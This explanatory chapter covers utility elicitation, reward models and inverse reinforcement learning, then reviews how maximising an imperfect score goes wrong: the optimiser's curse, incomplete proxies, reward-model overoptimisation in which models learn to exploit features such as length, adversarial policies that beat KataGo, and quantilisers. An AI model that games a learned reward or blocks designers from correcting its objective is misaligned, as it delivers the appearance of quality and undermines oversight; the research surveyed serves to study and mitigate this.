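Analysts reduce the number of questions by describing each outcome with *attributes*, such as cost and travel time, and finding a formula that combines a separate utility for each attribute. In their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain when this works. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013; first published in 1997) summarises the main conditions.

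An attribute is *preferentially independent* if the person's ranking of its levels doesn't depend on the levels of the other attributes. It is *utility independent* if the person's ranking of lotteries over its levels doesn't depend on them either. Travel time is preferentially independent for a traveller who always prefers shorter trips. But if she will gamble on a faster train only when the ticket is cheap, travel time is not utility independent.

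Suppose that every attribute, and every group of attributes, is utility independent of the rest. Then the utility function satisfies

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ),

where each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1. The constant kᵢ is the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best level and all the others at their worst, so one standard gamble is enough to find it. The best outcome has a utility of 1, which determines K:

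1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂) … (1 + Kkₙ).

This is the *multiplicative* form. If the constants kᵢ add up to 1, then K = 0 and the formula reduces to the *additive* form, u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ. If single attributes are utility independent but groups of them are not, the formula can need a separate constant for every nonempty set of attributes, which makes 1,023 constants for ten attributes.

Suppose a traveller judges holidays by the diving and the hotel. The best diving with the worst hotel is worth 0.6 to her, and the best hotel with the worst diving is worth 0.3. Then

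1 + K = (1 + 0.6K)(1 + 0.3K) = 1 + 0.9K + 0.18K².

Subtracting 1 from both sides and dividing by K gives 1 = 0.9 + 0.18K, so K = 5/9. The coefficient of u₁u₂ is Kk₁k₂ = 5/9 × 0.18 = 0.1, and her utility function is

u = 0.6u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.1u₁u₂.

The last term is a bonus for having good diving and a good hotel together. If her answers had been 0.8 and 0.6, the same calculation would give K = −5/6 and a last term of −0.4u₁u₂. The term would be negative because each good feature would partly make up for the lack of the other.

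The additive form requires the stronger condition that the person cares only about the probabilities for each attribute separately. An analyst can test this by offering her a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives her the best diving and the best hotel, and tails gives her the worst of both. In the second, heads gives her the best diving and the worst hotel, and tails gives her the worst diving and the best hotel. Both tosses give her an even chance of the best or worst of each attribute, so someone with additive utilities would be indifferent between them. This traveller gets an expected utility of 0.5 from the first and 0.45 from the second, so an additive function can't represent her preferences.

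With additive utilities, a plan with at least as high an expected utility on every attribute is at least as good overall, whatever the weights. Ha and Haddawy show that this can fail with the multiplicative form. Suppose u = u₁u₂, where u₁ is the utility of the diving and u₂ that of the hotel, so neither is worth anything without the other. One plan gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so it averages 1/2 on each attribute but always has a utility of 0. Another gives each of those results with probability 1/4 and (1/3, 1/3) with probability 1/2. It averages only 5/12 on each attribute but has a higher expected utility, 1/18.

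According to Chajewska and Koller, researchers who looked for simple additive structure in databases of people's utilities rarely found it. A more flexible model adds up utilities for groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012; first published in 2007) applies this model to choosing a rental car. The cars have 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations, but the model needs only 13 groups and 378 parameters. Most questions concern a few attributes at a time, which helps because people have difficulty comparing outcomes on more than five or six. Only the questions about the best and worst levels of each group involve whole cars.

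### When equivalent questions get different answers

In a standard gamble, the analyst fixes a guaranteed outcome and asks what probability would make a lottery equally good. This method is called *probability equivalence*. In *certainty equivalence*, the analyst fixes the lottery and asks which guaranteed outcome is equally good. Suppose u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0. Someone who is indifferent between a guaranteed $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing then has u($40) = 0.5. If the analyst then asks what chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, is as good as a guaranteed $40, that person should answer 0.5.

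People's answers often differ between methods. *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, a 1982 paper, found that certainty equivalence generally makes people look more willing to take risks than probability equivalence does. In the example, the man might answer 0.6 to the second question, which would make him look more cautious. The paper concludes that results like this make it difficult to speak of *the* utility function of a person.

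*Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989) used the same two methods and found that the size and direction of the bias depend on the probability in the gamble and on how far apart its outcomes are. Showing people an explicit starting number could also change both. An analyst therefore can't remove the bias with one fixed correction.

Two methods can give different utilities even when a person's answers are consistent. In a *time trade-off*, respondents say how many years of life they would give up to avoid an illness. If ten years with frequent headaches are as good as seven healthy years, the usual calculation gives the headaches a utility of 7/10. This assumes that every healthy year adds the same utility. For a person whose utility for t healthy years is √(t/10), seven healthy years are worth 0.84, so in a standard gamble they would answer 0.84 for the headaches.

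The length of time in the question also affects the utilities obtained. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, used time trade-offs and standard gambles to ask members of the British public about three states of osteoarthritis. The utilities tended to be lower when the question covered a respondent's remaining life expectancy instead of ten years.

Differences between choosing and pricing are harder to explain. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but ask a higher price to sell the second bet. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), takes such reversals as evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than merely reporting ones they already had. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* (2022), likewise found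 that people's attitudes to risk reversed when the method of measuring them changed, and describe risk preferences as "constructed on the fly".

There is also evidence that people can answer reliably. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987) reports a study in which people judged air pollution policies by their cost and the illnesses and deaths they would cause. Their direct judgements of outcomes were quite stable over two weeks. This result is compatible with the biases above, because a person's answers to two questions can each stay the same over time and still contradict each other.

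If people already have utility functions but make mistakes in reporting them, an analyst can treat their answers as measurements with errors and try to correct the errors. *Debiasing or regularisation* discusses such a correction for health states. As its title suggests, the correction might uncover a true preference or might only impose order on answers that had none. People are more likely to have a settled preference between commuting times than about accepting a 0.2 chance of death in exchange for a cure. Where they have no settled preference, the result depends partly on the choice of method, and the analyst has nothing outside the interview to check it against.

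Bielza and colleagues recommend asking in several ways and then reaching a consensus from the answers. Contradictions among the answers help to locate errors if the person has a settled preference, and show him what he still has to decide if he doesn't.

### Choosing with an incomplete utility function

An analyst often doesn't need the whole utility function. Wellman (1985), in *Reasoning About Preference Models*, built a program that accepts general statements, such as that more of an attribute is better or that each extra unit adds less, and uses them to rule out options. For example, a driver who dislikes longer trips and risk should prefer a trip certain to take 28 minutes to route Y, which takes 28 minutes on average, and the analyst can conclude this without asking him anything else.

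Ha and Haddawy alternate between eliminating plans and asking questions. They assume that the utility function is additive and that the utilities for the separate attributes are known, but not the weights. Suppose that three holidays have these expected scores, where 1 is best:

| Holiday | Cost | Diving | Travel time | Cost + diving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Island | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
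| Atoll | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

No holiday is at least as good as another on all three attributes, so the program cannot eliminate any yet. It then asks the user how much better the diving would have to be to make up for a given increase in cost. If the answer implies that cost and diving have equal weight, the program can add their scores. Coast now beats Island on both the combined score and travel time, so the program can eliminate Island whatever the weight on travel time. The user may then be able to choose between the other two without further questions.

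Learning that a different pair of attributes had equal weight would have eliminated no holidays. The cheaper holidays have worse diving, so no holiday beats another on both, and learning the trade-off between cost and diving can therefore eliminate some. Ha and Haddawy use a *rank correlation*, a measure of how similarly two attributes order the remaining plans, to choose the question likely to eliminate the most plans. They added this method to the DRIPS planner and applied it to treating blood clots in deep veins.

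Chajewska and Koller's program starts from a database of utility functions obtained in earlier interviews with other people. They assume that people fall into several types, and that the parameters of the utility function follow a normal distribution within each type. The program can then use a few answers from a new person to estimate their whole utility function and how uncertain that estimate is.

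These probabilities can also be used to calculate what a question is worth. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers want to minimise their average time, so that u(30) = 0.75, and 30 per cent have a 45-minute deadline, so that u(30) = 1. For a driver of unknown type, the average u(30) is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.825. Route Y is worth 0.8 to both types, so the program should recommend X. If it asks about the deadline first, it can recommend Y to drivers without one. This gains 0.05 with probability 0.7, so the question is worth 0.035. The calculation assumes that the difference between 20 and 60 minutes matters equally to both types, which the interviews can't establish.

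*Minimax regret*, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed for elicitation, doesn't need a database or probabilities. Let U be the set of utility functions that fit the answers so far. The maximum regret of choosing x is

MR(x) = max over x′ and over u in U of [ u(x′) − u(x) ],

which is the most utility the person could lose by taking x instead of the best option. The program recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret.

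Suppose that option A scores (0.9, 0.2) on two attributes, option B scores (0.5, 0.6), and the first attribute has a weight w between 0.4 and 0.7. The second has a weight of 1 − w. Then

u(A) = 0.2 + 0.7w, u(B) = 0.6 − 0.1w and u(A) − u(B) = 0.8w − 0.4.

At w = 0.4, A is worse by 0.08, and at w = 0.7, B is worse by 0.16. These are their maximum regrets, so the program recommends A. A program that maximized worst-case utility would recommend B instead, because u(A) could be as low as 0.48 and u(B) is at least 0.53.

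If a possible loss of 0.08 is too much, one more question reduces the maximum regret to 0. A and B are equally good at w = 0.5, so the program asks whether w is above 0.5. It can do this by offering a choice between a certain outcome that is best on the first attribute and worst on the second, and a gamble with an even chance of the best on both attributes or the worst on both. If the person prefers the certain outcome, A is at least as good as B for every remaining weight, and if he prefers the gamble, B is at least as good as A.

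In Braziunas and Boutilier's version, the program finds the option it would recommend and the alternative that causes the most regret. It then asks about the parameter that could most reduce the regret between them. In the car-rental problem, most of their ways of choosing questions cut the maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Only those that included questions about whole cars reduced it to zero. The users were simulated, and Braziunas and Boutilier left tests with people, including tests of the effects of wording and question order, for later work.

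### A test on heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) used a related method with 26 people from academic communities. Earlier studies of organ allocation often asked which of two patients should have priority. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions mix up what people want with how to achieve it. They instead asked participants to compare results for the whole system, such as the years of life gained from each donor and the number of deaths on the waiting list. A separate program then searched for a policy that would produce good results.

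Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. In the two-option example, preferring A to B rules out every w below 0.5. A mistaken answer could therefore permanently rule out the correct weights, so Zilberstein and colleagues also tested the method on simulated answers with errors. Their method first narrows the weights this way for up to 30 questions. If the weights are still not precise enough, it switches to a slower procedure that is guaranteed to reach the required precision when the answers are consistent.

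The participants answered an average of about 40 questions each, ranging from 17 to 74. They then compared ten more random pairs of results. The fitted functions, which were weighted sums of six attributes, matched 75.8 per cent of these later answers, or 80 per cent excluding those marked "too close to call". Many of the errors were on pairs that the function scored as nearly equal. Counting a prediction as correct if it was within 0.1 of agreeing with the answer raised the 80 per cent figure to 93.6 per cent.

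On average, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. But they disagreed widely about the second weight, which had a standard deviation of 0.20 between participants. In a simulation based on records from 2019, a policy optimised for the average weights reached 95 per cent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current American policy. A simple rule that gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years reached 92 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on precise weights.

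### Reward models

A designer can also collect many choices and fit a function to them afterwards. This is the usual way to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores a language model's responses according to what people prefer. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The standard assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which

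P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give each response a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. A later section covers what happens when a program maximises the learned score.

The formula is a case of what economists call logit choice. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) places it in a wide family of models of near-rational agents, who tend to choose the better option.

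Only differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

The unit of a Bradley–Terry score also means something different from the unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Differences in Bradley–Terry scores measure how consistently people choose one option over another, whereas standard gambles measure how much risk a person would accept to get a better outcome. If raters always notice a spelling mistake, they may reject the misspelt response 95 per cent of the time, which implies a difference of about 2.9. The choice between two pieces of medical advice matters far more, but if raters split 60 to 40 over which is safer, the difference is only 0.4.

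The model doesn't distinguish an undecided rater from a divided group. A rater who picks A over B 60 per cent of the time produces the same scores as a group in which 60 per cent firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Some patterns of disagreement don't fit any scores. Suppose a third of the raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

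A utility function can also fit comparisons well without explaining other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, such as ones involving different animals or countries. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, but the paper found a gap between these preferences and the models' other behaviour.

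### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a person's observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. The person doesn't have to answer hypothetical questions, but many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Less trivial ambiguities matter more in practice. Suppose a driver always takes the 40-minute road through Northgate instead of the hilly 50-minute road through Millbridge. She may want to save time or avoid hills, and her choices between these two roads can't show which, however many are observed. If Northgate closes and the alternatives are Millbridge or a flat road that takes 60 minutes, the best recommendation is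 Millbridge if she wants to save time and the flat road if she wants to avoid hills.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards are consistent with each of several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. They note that several rewards often fit equally well, even with unlimited data.

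For an agent that follows the logit rule, a short calculation shows how much remains unknown. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing, and let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes a. Define V(s) as the logarithm of Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions. The logit rule then gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward r(s, a) plus γ times the average V of the next state s′,

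r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

An observer can measure π but not V. For any choice of V, the formula gives a reward that would produce exactly the observed behaviour. The last two terms are the shaping bonus from the previous section, averaged over the next state, with −V as the potential. Shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which makes it useful to a designer but also prevents an observer from detecting it.

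More varied observations can resolve this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for agents of this kind, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing how they act with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough. Each situation gives a version of the equation above with its own π and V. The reward must be the same in both, which rules out nearly all choices of V.

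Sometimes the ambiguity doesn't need to be resolved. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that to compute an optimal policy, it is enough to find a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. For example, while both roads are open, a navigation program can recommend Northgate without knowing why the driver prefers it.

All of these results also depend on an assumption about how a person's wants lead to actions. An observer who assumed that a losing chess beginner plays perfectly would have to conclude that the beginner wants to lose. Similarly, many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would wait 31 days for $110 rather than 30 days for $100. Someone with a constant discount factor and a fixed value for each sum would make the same choice in both cases. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement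 Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies what an observer can infer about agents who don't discount at a constant rate.

If the utility function is unrestricted, an observer can explain any behaviour as maximising utility. Yamin and colleagues note that the observer can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does after each observation and 0 to everything else. They rule this out by requiring utility to depend only on the action and the true state of the world, not on what the agent has observed.

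Beliefs and wants can be hard to separate. A driver who avoids route Y may hate delays or may overestimate the chance of a jam. Asking him how likely a jam is would help if his answer matched the belief he acts on. Yamin and colleagues tested for this match in language models by asking them separately for a probability and a decision on medical cases. The decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

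### Using language models to ask and predict

Language models can conduct the interview in ordinary conversation. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) gives a mathematical model of when a chatbot should ask users about their preferences. The designer can choose how to balance total utility against fairness between users. Like Chajewska and Koller's method, the model starts from a distribution of preferences across the population. The main version assumes that the chatbot has the exact distribution. The paper notes that this may be unrealistic, since a language model's data can be incomplete or biased.

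*TO-GATE* (2025) trains a language model to ask better clarifying questions by penalising ineffective ones, and to summarise what it has learned. The paper reports the best results so far on standard tests of elicitation, but the conversations in its data were generated by GPT-4 imitating users. Simulated users may be more consistent than real ones, so such tests may miss the effects of wording found in experiments with people.

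In the heart-transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether language models could predict people's choices better than a weighted sum. The models received thirteen participants' answers and their written explanations of some of those answers. From these alone, the best of the three models correctly predicted 73.1 per cent of the ten extra choices each person made. When the models also received the person's fitted weights, the best figure rose to 79.2 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for the weighted sum alone. The last two figures differ by only four of the 130 choices, which is too few to show that the weighted sum is better, but the written explanations produced no measurable improvement over it.

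## What maximisation does to an inaccurate score

Every method in the last section leaves some error in the utility function or reward model. An agent takes the option with the highest score, and an overrated option is more likely to have the highest score than an underrated one. The score of the option it takes therefore tends to be too high, even if scores are too low as often as they are too high and the errors cancel out in an average over all the options.

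### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. This average rises to 1.54 for 10 options and 2.51 for 100. It reaches only about 4.9 for a million options, because extreme errors are rare.

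The result doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then V(a) is at least V(b), and μ(a) is at most μ(b), so

V(a) − μ(a) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The errors don't affect which option is b, so the right-hand side averages 0 if each estimate is correct on average. The left-hand side, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, therefore averages at least 0, and more than 0 if the errors sometimes give an option other than b the highest estimate.

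The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ. A correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) gives these figures for three options whose true values are a distance Δ apart:

| Δ | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Their original paper gave 0.22 for Δ = 1, less than half the right figure, because of an error in the simulation.

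An analyst can be disappointed with the result and still have chosen well. If all the estimates are equally reliable, and the analyst had no prior reason to favour any option, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The overestimate does harm when the analyst compares it with a figure that has no error, such as a known price. An analyst who pays 1 for the best-looking of 100 worthless options expects a profit of about 1.5 but loses 1.

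### Correcting the scores before choosing

The estimates may also differ in reliability, and then the curse can lead to the wrong option. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. Suppose that the true values of options of this kind follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and that the error in the estimate has variance e. The expected true value, given the estimate, is

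m + [v / (v + e)] · (estimate − m).

This correction moves every estimate towards m, and moves the unreliable ones furthest. If m = 0 and v = 1, an option with an estimate of 2.0 and an error variance of 3 has a corrected score of 2.0 × 1/4 = 0.5. An option with an estimate of 1.2 and an error variance of 0.5 has a corrected score of 1.2 × 2/3 = 0.8. The second option is the better choice, although its estimate is much lower.

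An analyst who chooses by the corrected scores is not disappointed on average, because each score is the expected true value given the estimates and the choice depends only on those estimates.

All this depends on v, the variance of the true values. If v is above 3.25, the first option has the higher corrected score after all. When similar decisions recur, an analyst can estimate v from past results. Internet companies, for example, run many randomised experiments on their products and launch the changes that did best. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this selection biases the measured effects upwards and makes the confidence intervals invalid. A 2025 version notes that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior distribution, arguably more so after selection, and therefore adds a correction factor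 specific to each experiment. For a decision with no comparable past cases, v is largely a guess.

With random errors of this kind, considering more options is still worthwhile. If the true values and the errors both have variance 1, the highest-scoring of 10 options has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. With 100 options, these averages rise to 3.55 and 1.77, so half of the apparent gain is real.

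### When the score leaves something out

A score can also be wrong because it ignores something the person cares about. A *proxy* is a score that an agent maximises in place of the objective its designer intended. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse proxies that include only some of the attributes that matter.

In their example, a website recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the attributes' squares at or below 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement quality.

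Suppose that the first two attributes start at 1 each and the last two at 7 each, and that the system raises the first pair equally while lowering the second pair equally:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

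At first the proxy works well, because the site had too little of what the proxy measures. Beyond a proxy score of 10, each gain does more harm than good, and the site ends up worse than it began. Correcting for random error wouldn't help, because it would shrink every proxy score by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising any such incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.) Second, at least one of the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough.

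Both conditions hold, for example, when utility is −2^(−x) − 2^(−y), x + y can't exceed 0, and the proxy is x. Utility is −2 at the start, when x and y are both 0. It falls to about −8 when x is 3 and y is −3, and to about −1,024 when x is 10 and y is −10. If y can't fall below −1, the second condition fails and the loss stops at 0.5. The first condition fails if utility is x + y and the sum can't exceed 10, because the agent can then trade y for x forever, one for one, without lowering utility.

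The theorem describes where the process ends, so it doesn't rule out large gains along the way. It also assumes that the agent keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible.

One way to prevent the loss is to make the agent leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. But the website in the table starts with all its resources in use, so the system could not improve anything while holding diversity and well-being at 7. The constraint would prevent the rise to 20 as well as the fall to 14.1.

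The other way is to let the designer change the proxy as conditions change. At each stage the designer picks the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use. For the website, the designer picks revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, and should then stop. If the designer pairs the most valuable attribute with the least valuable one and holds the rest fixed, the process converges to the best possible state. This assumes that the designer can observe all the attributes and compare their importance, and that the agent doesn't waste resources, move too quickly or prevent the designer from changing the proxy.

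### Answers selected by a learned reward

Experiments with reward models for language models give evidence of how a proxy diverges from the true objective. A simple way to use a reward model is *best-of-N sampling*, in which the language model generates N answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Another way is to train the language model to generate answers that score well.

Researchers measure how hard they have pushed by how far the answers have moved from what the original model would write. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

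K = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing answer y, and π(y) is the probability after selection or training. Best-of-N sampling corresponds to a divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 3.6 for 100.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the best-known early experiments. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, they trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and they then optimised answers against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then stopped rising or fell, with both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

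R = d(α − β log d), with d = √K,

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. On this curve, the gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1. It is back to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the divergence.

Some newer training methods adjust the language model directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgements as the standard and found over-optimisation in these methods too. The same formula fitted their data well. Smaller models learned to exploit length, a simple feature that correlated with approval in the training data. Correcting for length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that rewarding length was only one of several errors.

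More data makes a better proxy, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of true rewards, with standard deviation σ. They prove that no method can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons in the data and p is the proportion of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The K part of this bound is close to the optimiser's-curse figures. With σ = 1, best-of-N sampling from 3, 10 and 100 answers has bounds of 0.93, 1.67 and 2.69. A selector that knew the true rewards would gain 0.85, 1.54 and 2.51.

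To test the part about data, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, that a 70-billion-parameter gold model had labelled. For each proxy they sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that any N achieved. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. A linear fit in log M did almost as well, and slightly better in one set of tests with noisy labels, so the results are stronger evidence that the growth is slow than that it follows √log M exactly.

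The theory also suggests that K, which sets how hard to optimise, should grow roughly as log(pM), because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In the theoretical model, however, a larger K would do no harm, because the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons. That proxy already includes Smith and Winkler's correction, so maximising it can't lower the true reward on average. A reward model trained in the usual way has no such guarantee.

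Several groups have therefore tried to make proxies more cautious. One method that can reduce over-optimisation is pessimistic scoring, which marks down answers whose quality is uncertain; Aouad and colleagues cite work on it by Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025). Another method is to combine several reward models, so that a bad answer has to get a high score from all of them. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023, and according to their paper's title, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Reward models trained on the same data tend to share errors, and combining models can't reveal an error they all make.

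All these experiments used another model, the gold model, as the standard of what is good. This lets researchers measure the decline precisely, but the gold model may also leave out things that people care about.

### Go positions that an opponent looks for

In the cases so far, the agent's own maximisation led it to the errors in its score. In a game, the opponent can lead it to them instead. A program's evaluation function may be right about nearly every position that comes up in ordinary play, and the program can still lose to an opponent who steers towards the positions it misjudges.

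Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to find such exceptions in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well in the ordinary sense. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

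KataGo's Monte Carlo tree search scores the positions it reaches with the same network that produced the mistaken evaluation. The search can correct the error only if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network scores correctly.

Wang and colleagues found that training KataGo on games against the attacker did not remove its core weakness. Such training corrects the program's errors in positions the attacker has already found, but a new attacker can search for others. An ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because it measures how often the program is wrong in typical positions, while an attacker only needs some positions it can reach where the program is wrong.

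### Turner's argument against searching for high ratings

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that designers should not build agents that search for plans an evaluator rates highly. In a system for making diamonds, for example, one part might propose plans while another, the *grader*, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the first part searches for the plan with the highest grade, a plan that scores well by exploiting a mistake in the grader serves as well as one that would make diamonds. To prevent this, the grader would have to be right about every plan the search could find, and a better search would find more of its mistakes.

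As an alternative, Turner proposes an agent whose values guide its thinking but are not what it maximises. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, he argues that such values don't have to withstand a determined search for errors, because they influence which plans the agent thinks about next. People who value learning don't want to find the experience that would best fool them into thinking they had learned something. If they saw that a plan would fool them in this way, they would avoid it because they would learn less.

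Critics reply that this moves the problem from the grader to the values. Training might produce subtly mistaken values just as it might produce a subtly mistaken grader, and a capable agent would then pursue those values. To show that one design is safer, Turner would have to compare the two kinds of mistake. Critics also doubt that it helps for an agent to consider only two or three plans, as people often do. If the process that produces those plans selects strongly for the wrong thing, the plans will be bad before the agent compares them. If it doesn't select strongly for anything, the agent may not be very capable.

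A third reply is that for some tasks the agent has to plan with a model of the world and a learned score, because nobody can demonstrate the task and trial and error is too slow or dangerous.

The optimiser's curse partly supports Turner's case, since the best-looking of 3 plans is overrated by much less than the best-looking of 100. But those figures apply only if the plans had not already been selected from a larger set. If designers trained the part that proposes plans to get high grades from the same grader, even 3 proposals could all score well because of the grader's mistakes. Turner's case is strongest against systems that search very widely for a high grade, and weaker as a reason to trust an agent's own values.

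### Quantilisers

One way to limit the damage is to maximise less. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* in 2016. Her example of the danger is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a *base distribution* of actions, such as the things that human traders do. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser among the actions in that distribution.

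If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, a quantiliser chooses a with probability at most D(a)/q. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative, including costs that the designer never thought of,

expected cost ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] · c(a) = (expected cost under D) / q.

Suppose that one human plan in 10,000 causes a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, so that the expected harm from imitating people is 0.1. A maximiser might choose the disastrous plan every time, for an expected harm of 1,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 has at most ten times the expected harm of imitating people, which is 1.

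If the proxy scores of human plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the choice of q looks like this:

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.33 |

Of these values, 0.2 gives the best guarantee. But finding the best q requires knowing the expected cost of ordinary behaviour, which is difficult when the cost comes from something the designer has overlooked.

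Best-of-N sampling has a similar bound. It can choose an answer only if that answer is among the N draws, so its probability of choosing any given answer is at most N times the original. In the example above, the best of 10 draws averages 1.54, slightly below the 1.75 of a quantiliser with the same bound.

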